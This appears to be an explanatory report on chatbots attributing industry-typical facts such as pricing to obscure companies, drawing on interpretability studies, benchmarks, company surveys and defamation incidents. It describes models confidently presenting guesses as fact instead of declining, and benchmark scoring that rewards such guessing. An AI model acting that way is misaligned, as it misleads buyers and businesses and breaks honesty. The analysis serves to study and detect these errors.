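| Proposed reason | Larger models compress information more, so rare facts merge into common patterns | Larger models memorise separate facts faster, so they have less need of categories |

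Both studies kept the amount of training text fixed as the models grew. Their measurements can still both be right, because a model might get better at storing separate facts but still produce the more frequent one when two facts fit nearly the same wording. Their explanations are harder to reconcile, because they conflict on whether the merging of facts increases or decreases with model size.

Sobotka and colleagues tested part of their explanation and found that larger Pythia models did memorise the invented facts faster and showed a smaller induction advantage in the first 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues took the link between size and compression from earlier research and did not measure it. In both studies, other things changed along with model size. Sobotka and colleagues kept the Pythia and OLMo 2 models' original learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes a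 model. Zhang and colleagues' larger models came from several families.

If the training text includes a page about Harrow's file uploads, the overshadowing result suggests that a larger model is more likely to miss it. If the text includes nothing on the subject, the induction result is more relevant, and it suggests that a larger model would rely on the category less. But developers usually increase the training text along with the model, and Sobotka and colleagues point out that larger models may just need more exposure before they form categories. So neither study can show whether a new commercial chatbot will make the error more often than the one it replaces.

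### Why the model doesn't decline

A chatbot can reply that it has no information about Harrow even when the industry's answer is the most probable one. Developers train chat models to do this, and researchers have found some of the internal signals involved.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a normally active circuit leads it to say it doesn't have enough information. When the question concerns a familiar subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the question concerns an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, the circuit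 stays active and the model declines.

To test this account, Anthropic switched on the "known answer" features while the model processed a question about Batkin. The model then claimed, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Activating the features stopped the model from refusing but gave it no facts about Batkin, so it made up a plausible answer.

The same thing can happen without intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the feature may still become active and suppress the refusal. Anthropic's published examples involve people. Its method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

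Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that responded to one group and not the other. The best features distinguished known from unknown subjects in all four categories.

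These features also appear to respond to companies. In an appendix that tests them on sentences about other subjects, including Walmart, FedEx and Honda, the known-entity feature responds to the name Dropbox. However, all the companies listed are household names, and the refusal experiments used only players, films, cities and songs.

In those experiments, the researchers strengthened or removed a feature and counted refusals on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The idea that recognition switches off a refusal therefore has good support in Claude 3.5 Haiku but weak support in the other two models, where refusal seems to depend on whether the "unknown"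 signal appears.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made Gemma 2 2B draw less information from the subject's name, even when the subject was well known. If the same holds for companies, an unfamiliar name would make the model more likely to decline to answer, and any answer it did give would depend more on the rest of the question, which describes the industry.

### Half-familiar names

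Harrow is also a London borough and a famous school, so a model has certainly processed the word many times. That familiarity might be enough to keep the model from refusing to answer, even though it provides no information about payroll software.

No one has tested this with companies, but Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar check with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models should not have recognised any of them. The table gives the share of song titles that activated each feature.

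| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features tend to respond as expected, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity feature failed to respond to nearly half of the titles. Some titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons, since songs often share their names with older songs or common phrases. Company names have the same problem, because many are also ordinary words, surnames or place names.

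In another example from the paper, Gemma 2 2B had no reliable information about a player named Leo Barnhorst, but it stated that he was born in Berlin instead of declining to answer. The surname sounds German, so this may be a case of the name bias that Saynova and colleagues describe. When the researchers moderately strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model replied that it had no access to such personal details. When they strengthened it much more, the model began to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player.

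A model may also recognize a company for one thing, such as a lawsuit or a sponsored football team, but have no information about its prices. The features that Ferrando and colleagues selected indicate whether a subject is familiar, not whether the model can answer a particular question about it. A moderately known firm could therefore be at greater risk than an unknown one, because its name is familiar enough to prevent a refusal. This is a prediction from the mechanism, not a finding about companies.

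The models' internal activity contains some information about how reliable each answer is. In an earlier model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature linked to uncertainty whose level was usually different before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer, the feature could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test excluded cases where the model declined to answer, so the signal was present even when the model answered.

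Asking a model directly whether it knows a subject is less informative. When Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject and had to answer yes or no, it leaned towards yes.

### Why guessing pays

Training could in principle teach a model to act on such signals. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Developers use such scores to compare and improve their models, which favors models that always give an answer.

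The argument is especially strong for questions that an industry norm can answer. If 80% of vendors charge per employee, as in the invented example, guessing per-employee pricing for a randomly chosen vendor earns 0.8 points on average. Guessing the most common founding year earns about 0.024 points, since that year was right for about 2.4% of the listed companies in Havaldar and Santus's data. Both guesses beat the zero for declining to answer, but the pricing guess earns over 30 times as much as the founding-year guess.

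Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how large the deduction is. The table shows what each guess would earn on average.

| Points for a wrong answer | "I don't know" | "Per employee" (80% likely) | "1994" (2.4% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.95 |
| −9 | 0 | −1.00 | −8.76 |

With a one-point deduction for wrong answers, guessing the founding year no longer improves the expected score, but guessing the pricing still does. Only a much larger deduction makes declining the better choice for both. Training that moderately penalises wrong answers could therefore reduce fabrication while leaving many category misattributions in place. This conclusion comes from arithmetic with an assumed base rate, and no experiment has tested it on company claims.

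The same kind of grading does little to encourage hedging, because a grader that checks only for "per employee" awards the same point whether or not the answer contains "probably".

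## How often it happens and which companies it affects

No published study counts category misattribution separately. Forrester wrote in Search Engine Journal that substitution, the wider behaviour, happens "at a volume nobody is counting", and that still seems to be true. A researcher would have to apply the classification procedure to every claim to count category misattribution, but studies of company facts normally record only whether the answer was right.

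The existing evidence doesn't show how often this error happens, but it does show which companies models describe badly and when models answer instead of declining.

### Revenue questions about 17,621 companies

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, gave language models 197,011 questions, each asking for one company's revenue in one financial year. The questions covered the years 1980 to 2022 and 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges. Four models answered the full set from memory in February 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

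A program extracted the figure from each answer and sorted the answers into three outcomes:

- *Right*: the figure was within 10% of the true revenue.
- *Wrong number*: the figure was off by 10% or more.
- *No number*: the model gave no figure.

The models did much better on recent years. The larger Llama model gave correct answers about 2017 for 54% of companies but about 1995 for only 6%, although US companies' filings have been free to read online since 1995.

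To measure the effect of company size, Shah and colleagues used logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* of an outcome to other quantities:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + year effect

Market value is share price times number of shares, adjusted for inflation. The year effect removes differences between years. The odds of the outcome are p / (1 − p), and they are e^β times as high for a company ten times larger. The researchers ran the regression once for right answers and once for wrong numbers.

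| Model | β for a right answer | Odds multiplied by | β for a wrong number | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.05 | 2.9 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.01 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.29 | 3.6 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Right answers and wrong numbers both become more common as companies get larger. Both can rise together because the models sometimes gave no number at all, and they did this more often for small firms.

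The next table applies the multipliers for Llama 3 70B to an invented starting point.

| | Smaller company | Company ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15% | 33% |
| Wrong number | 30% | 34% |
| No number | 55% | 33% |
| Wrong numbers as a share of all numbers given | 67% | 51% |
| Wrong numbers as a share of all failures | 35% | 51% |

In this example, a question about the larger company is slightly more likely to get a wrong number, but any number given is also more likely to be right. Shah and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about larger companies, which is true as a share of questions asked but not, in this example, as a share of numbers given. Their charts by year use a third measure, wrong numbers as a share of failures, which makes the increase look steepest.

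The link between company size and correct answers held when the researchers allowed errors of 5% or 20% instead of 10%, and among 430 companies listed in all 43 years. GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave similar results on a sample of 8,600 questions. Models were also right more often about companies that got more public attention, measured by downloads of their filings, and less often about companies whose filings were hard to read.

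None of these wrong numbers is clearly a category misattribution, because no industry has a usual revenue in the way that payroll vendors have a usual pricing model. Under the procedure for classifying errors, most would count as fabrications, or as figures from another year or company. The pattern of when models answer and when they decline may carry over to Harrow, but this is uncertain because even the smallest listed company publishes accounts and Harrow does not. The models are also old, and no one appears to have repeated the revenue questions with models from 2026.

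### Are half-known companies more exposed than unknown ones?

The "known entity" signals inside some models suggested that half-known companies could be at greater risk than unknown ones. A simple product expresses the prediction:

> share of questions that produce the error = share the model answers × share of those answers based only on the industry

The first factor should rise as a company becomes better known, and the second should fall. With invented figures:

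| Company | Model answers | Answers based only on the industry | Questions that produce the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Half-known | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Famous | 98% | 5% | 5% |

Shah and colleagues' revenue results support the direction of both factors. Models gave numbers more often for larger companies, and the odds of a right number grew faster with company size than the odds of a wrong one. But the regression cannot show a peak at mid-sized companies, because the curve it fits can only rise or only fall with size.

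A more suggestive chart shows, for each company, the number of years for which Llama 3 70B gave the right revenue and the number for which it gave a wrong figure. Companies with high market values tended to have many of both. The model had apparently learned some of a company's figures and filled in the others, though this partial knowledge affected large firms here rather than mid-sized ones.

The main reason for doubt is that revenue is hard to guess. A model with no information about a small firm has no obvious figure to offer, which may be why it gives none. But when asked how a payroll vendor charges, it can give the answer typical of the industry. If that is enough to make it reply, the error could be as common for unknown companies as for half-known ones, or more common. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with questions about pricing or integrations, for companies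 ranging from famous to invented.

### Rare facts in older and newer models

The idea that models make more errors about obscure subjects comes largely from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which tested ten models from 2022 and earlier on about 14,000 questions. GPT-3, the strongest of them, answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered about 16% of those 4,000 correctly. Increasing model size mainly improved accuracy on popular subjects.

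A subject's popularity mattered much less for some kinds of question, such as which country something was in or which sport someone played. Accuracy on these was often high even for obscure subjects. The researchers attributed this to guessing, either from clues in names or by giving the most common answer, such as "red" to a question about colour. How a payroll vendor charges is a similar question, since there are only a few possible answers and one is more common than the others.

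Forrester relies on this study to argue that larger models will not help little-known companies, but newer results contradict the argument for rare facts that are somewhere on the web. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages of the kind that developers usually filter out of training text for facts on which two sources disagreed. They then asked 32 models 1,094 questions about these facts, without access to search. A model failed a question if it gave neither of the two accounts or added a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed on only 2% to 3% of the questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model failed on 81% and the largest on 8.5%.

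These facts are rare in a different sense from facts about Harrow. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia confirmed both accounts, and one of their examples is a question about Mother Teresa's birth date. No model can recall a price that nobody has published, so Forrester may well still be right about companies with almost no public record.

The study's other finding is less encouraging for companies that depart from common practice. Even the best model gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions. For nearly all the others it gave only one, and it was more likely to give the account that appeared in more documents, much as in the experiments on knowledge overshadowing.

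A model can have better recall and still answer when it should decline. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark covering economically relevant topics, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

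### Knowing the industry but not the company

Havaldar and Santus published the most recent test on real companies in August 2026, although the newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. Company size, measured by revenue, again predicted accuracy, but the pattern was less regular than in the US data. Accuracy changed steadily from each fifth of companies to the next only in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Models did best on companies from large English-speaking markets, and size did not fully explain the difference.

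Havaldar and Santus also broke down the results by type of fact. Answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 4 got roughly 77% of industry questions right in its weakest markets and 96% in its strongest. For founding years, its accuracy ranged from roughly 22% to 76%, compared with 25% for picking one of the four options at random. Category misattribution can arise when, as in some of these markets, the model can usually identify a company's industry but does no better than chance on its founding year.

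GPT-5 did not have this gap, answering at least about 93% of founding-year questions correctly in every group of markets. It had evidently learned details about listed companies with a Wikipedia page, as well as their industries. Neither result shows when a model would decline to answer, because the test had no "I don't know" option.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented names may be a closer comparison for a company with almost no public record. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 62,000 invented ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only names that did not appear in a collection of web text more than 2 trillion tokens long. The right response to a question about any of these names is to decline to answer, so they counted every other response as a hallucination.

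Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. The average rate was 16.2% when the question was whether the thing existed, and about twice that, 33.4%, when the question was what the name meant. "How does Harrow charge?" is closer to the second kind of question because it presupposes that there is an answer.

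Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two commercial models in the study, invented a location for 36% of the nonexistent events, works and places it was asked about.

Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things, rare and common. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject group, how often models declined to answer about invented names correlated strongly with how often they declined for rare real names (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and much more weakly with how often they declined for common ones (0.322). This gives some reason to expect that a model that describes invented festivals will also describe obscure companies. But the study did not include company names or the leading models of 2026.

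In 23 of the 64 responses in which a model declined, it went on to make specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 responses contained something false.

Web search often helps chatbots decline to answer questions about invented names, according to Jung and Gonen, because the search finds nothing. A search for Harrow would find its website, so a chatbot might be less cautious.

### Surveys by companies that sell monitoring

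Most figures on what chatbots state about ordinary businesses come from firms that sell help with the problem. In Searchable's survey, employees of 1,704 brands reviewed 32,556 statements about their own companies and marked 9.2% as false. The rate was 9.4% for companies with up to 50 staff and 6.3% for those with more than 250. This fits the revenue study, in which the figures models gave were more often wrong for smaller firms. In Searchable's survey, employees of companies with up to 50 staff most often marked statements as false when they were about software tools (12.8%) and pricing (11.8%), which both appear in the Harrow answer.

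The brands' own employees graded the statements, rather than Searchable's staff, which is a strength of the survey because employees know their own prices. But the brands used a tool that Searchable sells, and they may have joined because they already suspected errors. The survey's categories for false statements are outdated details, mistaken identity and fabrication, so an industry-level fact falsely attributed to a company would presumably count as a fabrication.

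Employees mark true guesses as correct, so the number of false statements can't serve as an upper limit on this error. If *f* is the share of all statements that are false category misattributions, and *b* is the base rate of the properties they describe, then the total share is

> f / (1 − b).

With a base rate of 80%, every false one that an employee catches would come with four true ones. Nobody has measured *f*.

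LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) is a press release reporting a study of 250 companies and announcing a paid service for correcting such errors. According to the release, four AI assistants identified a company's core purpose correctly in 92% of responses, its headquarters in 85% and its founders in 70%. About 23% of answers about pricing contained specific figures, many of which LLM Listed could not link to an authoritative source. This is close to testing whether the figures were supported, rather than whether they were true. But the release doesn't specify how many "many" is, and exact prices are rarely industry norms.

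The best candidates for actual cases come from *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, a study by the US marketing agency Seer Interactive. The agency collected 28,123 answers about itself from six AI services in May and June 2026. On average, 2.8% of answers were wrong and 31.2% were non-answers. The most common error, with 223 cases, was listing a San Diego office that the agency had closed. Another 109 answers listed services it does not offer, such as reputation management.

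Many marketing agencies offer reputation management, so the AI services seem to have attributed the industry's usual services to Seer. If so, this accounts for about one in seven of the wrong answers. Some AI services also called Seer a "general digital agency", though the company prefers to describe itself as an analytics-first consultancy. But Seer does not report what caused each error, and it notes that AI services sometimes misread its website or repeat outdated directory listings. Either could explain the extra services attributed to it.

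The average rate of non-answers is a poor measure of how often a chatbot admits to not knowing something. Seer describes non-answers as cases where the AI declined, but one of its examples is a list of Philadelphia agencies that left Seer out. The rate also depended on the type of question, with questions comparing agencies producing non-answers 80% of the time, far more often than direct questions did. Seer is not an obscure company, since the answers cited more than 9,000 different websites, and it sells the kind of analysis that the article describes.

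The research firm Gartner estimates that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, give false information about brands in roughly 2% of cases. This covers false statements from any cause, not just industry-level facts attributed to a named company. The business magazine Raconteur reported the estimate without explaining what counted as a case or who did the checking. Gartner's report recommends measures called TrustOps, and Gartner (2026) predicts that half of enterprises will be investing in such strategies or related products by 2027, up from under 5%. Gartner has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on such decisions.

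### Two incidents

Two well-known cases of false AI claims about companies do not fit the definition of category misattribution, although both involve accusations that were true of other firms in the same line of business.

The first concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Bensinger recounts in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. When managers searched, they found the claim in the AI-generated text at the top of Google's results, and Google's search box suggested the settlement as soon as they typed the company's name. They tried Google's tools for correcting errors, without success, and then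 sued Google for defamation.

Most solar contractors have not settled a case over deceptive sales, so the claim about Wolf River does not describe what is usual in the industry. Some other solar companies had faced legal trouble, including four lenders that Minnesota's attorney general sued in 2024. Google's system may have taken the accusation from a report about other firms and attributed their legal problems to Wolf River, or it may have fabricated the claim.

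*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Running scams is not usual among publishers either. Google was contesting the finding in June 2026.

The second incident took place in Australia in 2023, when a group of academics made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry about the big four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Part of it came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to press reports that November, the submission wrongly described KPMG as the Commonwealth Bank's auditor and tied it to a financial-planning scandal there. The academics also wrote that the liquidators of Probuild, a failed building company, were suing Deloitte over its audits, although Deloitte had never audited Probuild. They also blamed Deloitte for false accounts at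 Patisserie Valerie, a British café chain audited by Grant Thornton. The firms objected, and the academics apologised. One of them, James Guthrie, accepted responsibility for using Bard.

The Patisserie Valerie claim attributes one specific firm's real scandal to a competitor. The Commonwealth Bank claim looks similar, with a real scandal and the wrong auditor, while the Probuild lawsuit seems to have been fabricated. Large audit firms commonly face legal claims when a client collapses, which may have made the allegations easier to believe, but this doesn't explain where the clients' names came from. The big four are among the best-documented companies in the world, so obscurity doesn't explain these errors either.

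## Why the errors pass ordinary accuracy checks

The solar contractor and the accounting firms complained because the claims about them were false and damaging. Neither Harrow nor a buyer who reads that Harrow charges per employee has a reason to complain. Most standard methods for checking such a claim are designed to detect statements that are false or that the model is unsure about, so they can miss a category misattribution, which may be true and which the model may be confident about.

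### Looking it up

The simplest check, a web search, works well for Harrow's founding year because the company register lists a different one. A search for the pricing claim mostly returns buyer's guides and other vendors' price pages, which show that payroll software usually costs a fixed amount per employee. A hurried checker may take this evidence about the category as support for the claim about Harrow.

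To catch the error, the checker has to notice that none of the results mention Harrow's prices, which takes more work than spotting a contradiction. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from biographies by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the statement. In another seven, finding the problem required reading a whole page, often because the page left out something it should have included if true. One of the seven was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities, which is easy to assume about a celebrity.

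A claim with a citation may still be unsupported. In the same 2023 study, Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. A chatbot could cite a genuine buyer's guide after an unsupported claim about Harrow.

Companies sometimes check for errors by auditing their own websites. Forrester argues in Search Engine Journal that such an audit cannot reveal this kind of error, because it covers only existing pages and the error arises when information was never published. Every word on Harrow's one-page website could be accurate, and chatbots might still attribute the industry's pricing to Harrow.

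### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore, the claim-by-claim method that Min and colleagues applied to biographies, turns the look-up into a score against a chosen source:

> score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers. If the source contained only documents about Harrow, the method would work as intended and mark all four category misattributions in the Harrow answer as unsupported, including the three true ones. It can fail when the source also covers other companies and the claims no longer identify Harrow.

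Splitting an answer into separate claims can leave a claim without the company's name. "It connects to popular accounting software" may become "The company connects to popular accounting software", which pages about many other vendors would support. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, measured a similar problem with people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. They had a program compare 726 claims from computer-written biographies with articles about everyone with that person's name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched a human's verdict and relied on the right person's article. For unsupported claims, the program was correct 22.4% of the time.

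Gunjal and Durrett then rewrote the claims as *molecular facts*, which add just enough detail to identify the subject, as in "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". This raised accuracy on unsupported claims to 38.8%, so the program still got most of them wrong.

The obvious detail to add to a claim about a company is its industry. "Harrow, the payroll software vendor" rules out Harrow School, but Harrow's competitors are payroll software vendors too. Adding much more detail would make the claim too specific. If it also included Harrow's address and founding year, a genuine Harrow price list that omitted them would no longer fully support it.

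Safe statements also raise claim-by-claim scores. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious facts, such as that the footballer Adil Rami "is part of a football squad". The model's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the uninformative ones scored 83.0%. SAFE, a related method that checks claims against web search results, gave the two sets 61.7% and 84.8%.

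Core, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, starts from a list of "bleached" claims, which are very likely to be true of anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person". It gives each claim *c* in an answer a weight based on how surprising the claim is to someone who already accepts the list:

> weight(c) = −log P(c | bleached claims)

Core uses the weights to choose between overlapping claims and drops any claim that a bleached claim already implies. Adding Core lowered the uninformative biographies' FActScore to 36.2%, below the 49.6% for ordinary ones.

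Users can write their own list, so someone checking payroll vendors could add per-employee pricing and links to accounting software. Those claims would then stop raising the Harrow answer's score, but Core would also drop the false claim about accounting software, which matters most to the buyer. An industry norm usually has exceptions, unlike "X is a person", which is true of every person. If the user left the norms off the list, Core would probably keep both claims and count them as usual.

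### Asking the same question several times

Some checks need no outside source. They assume that a model repeats what it has learned but varies its guesses. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues used, groups the samples by meaning and calculates

> H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. The table applies the formula to invented sets of ten answers about Harrow, using natural logarithms.

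| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When did Harrow start? | 2009 and 2011 three times each, 2014 and 2016 twice each | 1.37 |
| How does Harrow charge? | Per employee eight times, flat fee twice | 0.50 |
| How does Harrow charge? | Per employee ten times | 0 |

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes low entropy as a sign of factual grounding. By that measure, the last row of the table is the best-grounded answer, although the model has no information about Harrow's prices. Even the old models that Saynova and colleagues tested could give stable answers about invented names.

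Researchers have since tested these methods on confident, repeated errors. They mostly report a score called AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that stayed the same in all 15 samples. The second result is nearly true by definition, because identical answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong.

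Common misconceptions are a closer parallel to industry norms, because the training text favours one answer in both cases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and reported a score of 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but too little for reliable detection.

The broadest recent test is by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They ran 14 methods, including SelfCheckGPT, on closed-book answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To classify each error, they asked the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They distinguished three cases:

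- Some version of the question got a correct answer.
- No version got a correct answer, but in at least one the model expressed uncertainty.
- Every version got a wrong answer, and the model never expressed uncertainty.

They call the last case confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary, so "persistent error" is clearer here. Persistent errors don't have to repeat the same wrong answer each time, so they are a wider group than Tan and colleagues' repeated errors.

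Persistent errors initially made up 36% of all errors. When one of the instructions invited the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed uncertainty about those questions. But the remaining persistent errors were harder to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with 34.2% of the persistent errors without the invitation. Results varied widely between methods, and those that used the model's internal activity did better on these errors than those that relied on its wording.

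If a chatbot often admits ignorance, the answers it does give could therefore be harder to check with these methods. The questions covered trivia and other short facts, so it is unknown whether the remaining errors include industry-level claims. The test also covers only wrong answers, not unsupported claims that happen to be true.

Unsupported claims can be harder to detect in longer answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. When several of these claims came in a row, entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones. All five claims in the Harrow answer lack support, so a semantic entropy check might flag the first and miss the rest.

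### Asking a second model

Developers often have one language model judge another's answers. Without documents, the judge can rely only on its own parametric memory. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from biographies it had written this way, the estimated score was 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers with access to Wikipedia. Giving ChatGPT relevant Wikipedia passages lowered its estimate to 65.1%.

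Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

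Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, averaged 0.56. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where *n* is the actual number:

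> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges that agree provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent, but the three leading models alone had the most accurate majority vote on one of the two test sets.

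Hossain and colleagues don't explain why the judges make the same errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) suggests a possible reason, based on only a few cases. All the models on a panel gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 science problems. The paper excludes two of these and traces the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models followed. In one, every model reported an energy change per mole, as chemists usually do. An industry norm could mislead a panel about Harrow in the same way.

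However, some evidence suggests that different models often don't share the same errors. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error in every sample, and found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B also consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. Churilov found that invented software package names also mostly differ between models.

A second model may be good at catching errors that are peculiar to the first. But different models probably learn the same industry norms, because every developer has access to the same buyer's guides and vendor websites. No study has compared how well judges catch fabrications and category misattributions about companies. Even a panel of judges with independent errors would not know Harrow's prices, because none of them could have learned them.

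### A checker who knows the facts

A checker who avoids all these problems and can ask Harrow's staff about every claim will still pass most category misattributions if they ask only whether each claim is true.

Take an answer with ten category claims rewritten as claims about Harrow, each with a base rate of 80%. Assume that the claims are independent, so that one being true makes the others neither more nor less likely. On average, 10 × 0.8 = 8 of them will be true. The chance that all ten are true is

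> 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7%. About one such answer in nine would be free of false claims, even though the model had no information about the company. If the checker accepts any answer with at least eight true claims, 67.8% of such answers will pass.

Checkers with little time often test only a few claims. The table shows how the chances change with the base rate.

| Base rate | Average number true out of ten | Chance that all ten are true | Chance that three randomly chosen claims are all true |
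|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | 21.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% | 72.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% | 85.7% |

Real claims are probably not independent, because a vendor that is typical in one way is often typical in others. This doesn't change the average of eight true claims, but it can make all ten claims being true much more likely. In the extreme case, 80% of vendors would match the industry on all ten points and the rest on none, so the chance of ten true claims would be 80%.

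### Isn't 80% good enough?

An answer with an 80% chance of being right can be useful. Many business decisions rest on worse odds, and a buyer drawing up a rough budget would rather have the industry's usual pricing than nothing. That is a good reason for a model to give the industry figure and label it as an estimate: "About 80% of payroll vendors charge per employee, but I have no information about Harrow."

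Presented as a fact about Harrow, the same guess misleads, because it cannot tell the buyer whether Harrow is one of the exceptions. A model that relies only on the industry gives the same answer for every vendor. Before asking, the odds that Harrow charges per employee are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

> odds after = odds before × P(answer | Harrow charges per employee) / P(answer | it does not)
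>
> = 4 × 1 / 1 = 4

A buyer who already knew the industry has learned nothing, while one who didn't may take a 4-to-1 chance for a certainty.

That difference affects what the buyer does next. Suppose 80% of vendors connect to accounting software and transferring the figures by hand would cost the buyer $600 a year. The expected loss from trusting the guess is 0.2 × $600 = $120 in the first year, so it is worth spending $20 worth of time on a phone call to Harrow. But a buyer who has read that Harrow connects to accounting software sees no reason to call.

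The errors also fall entirely on atypical companies. Some vendors may have chosen a flat fee to stand out, and a buyer looking for a flat fee would never find them by asking the model. Combining many answers doesn't cancel out the errors. An analyst who asked about every vendor would conclude that none of them charges a flat fee.

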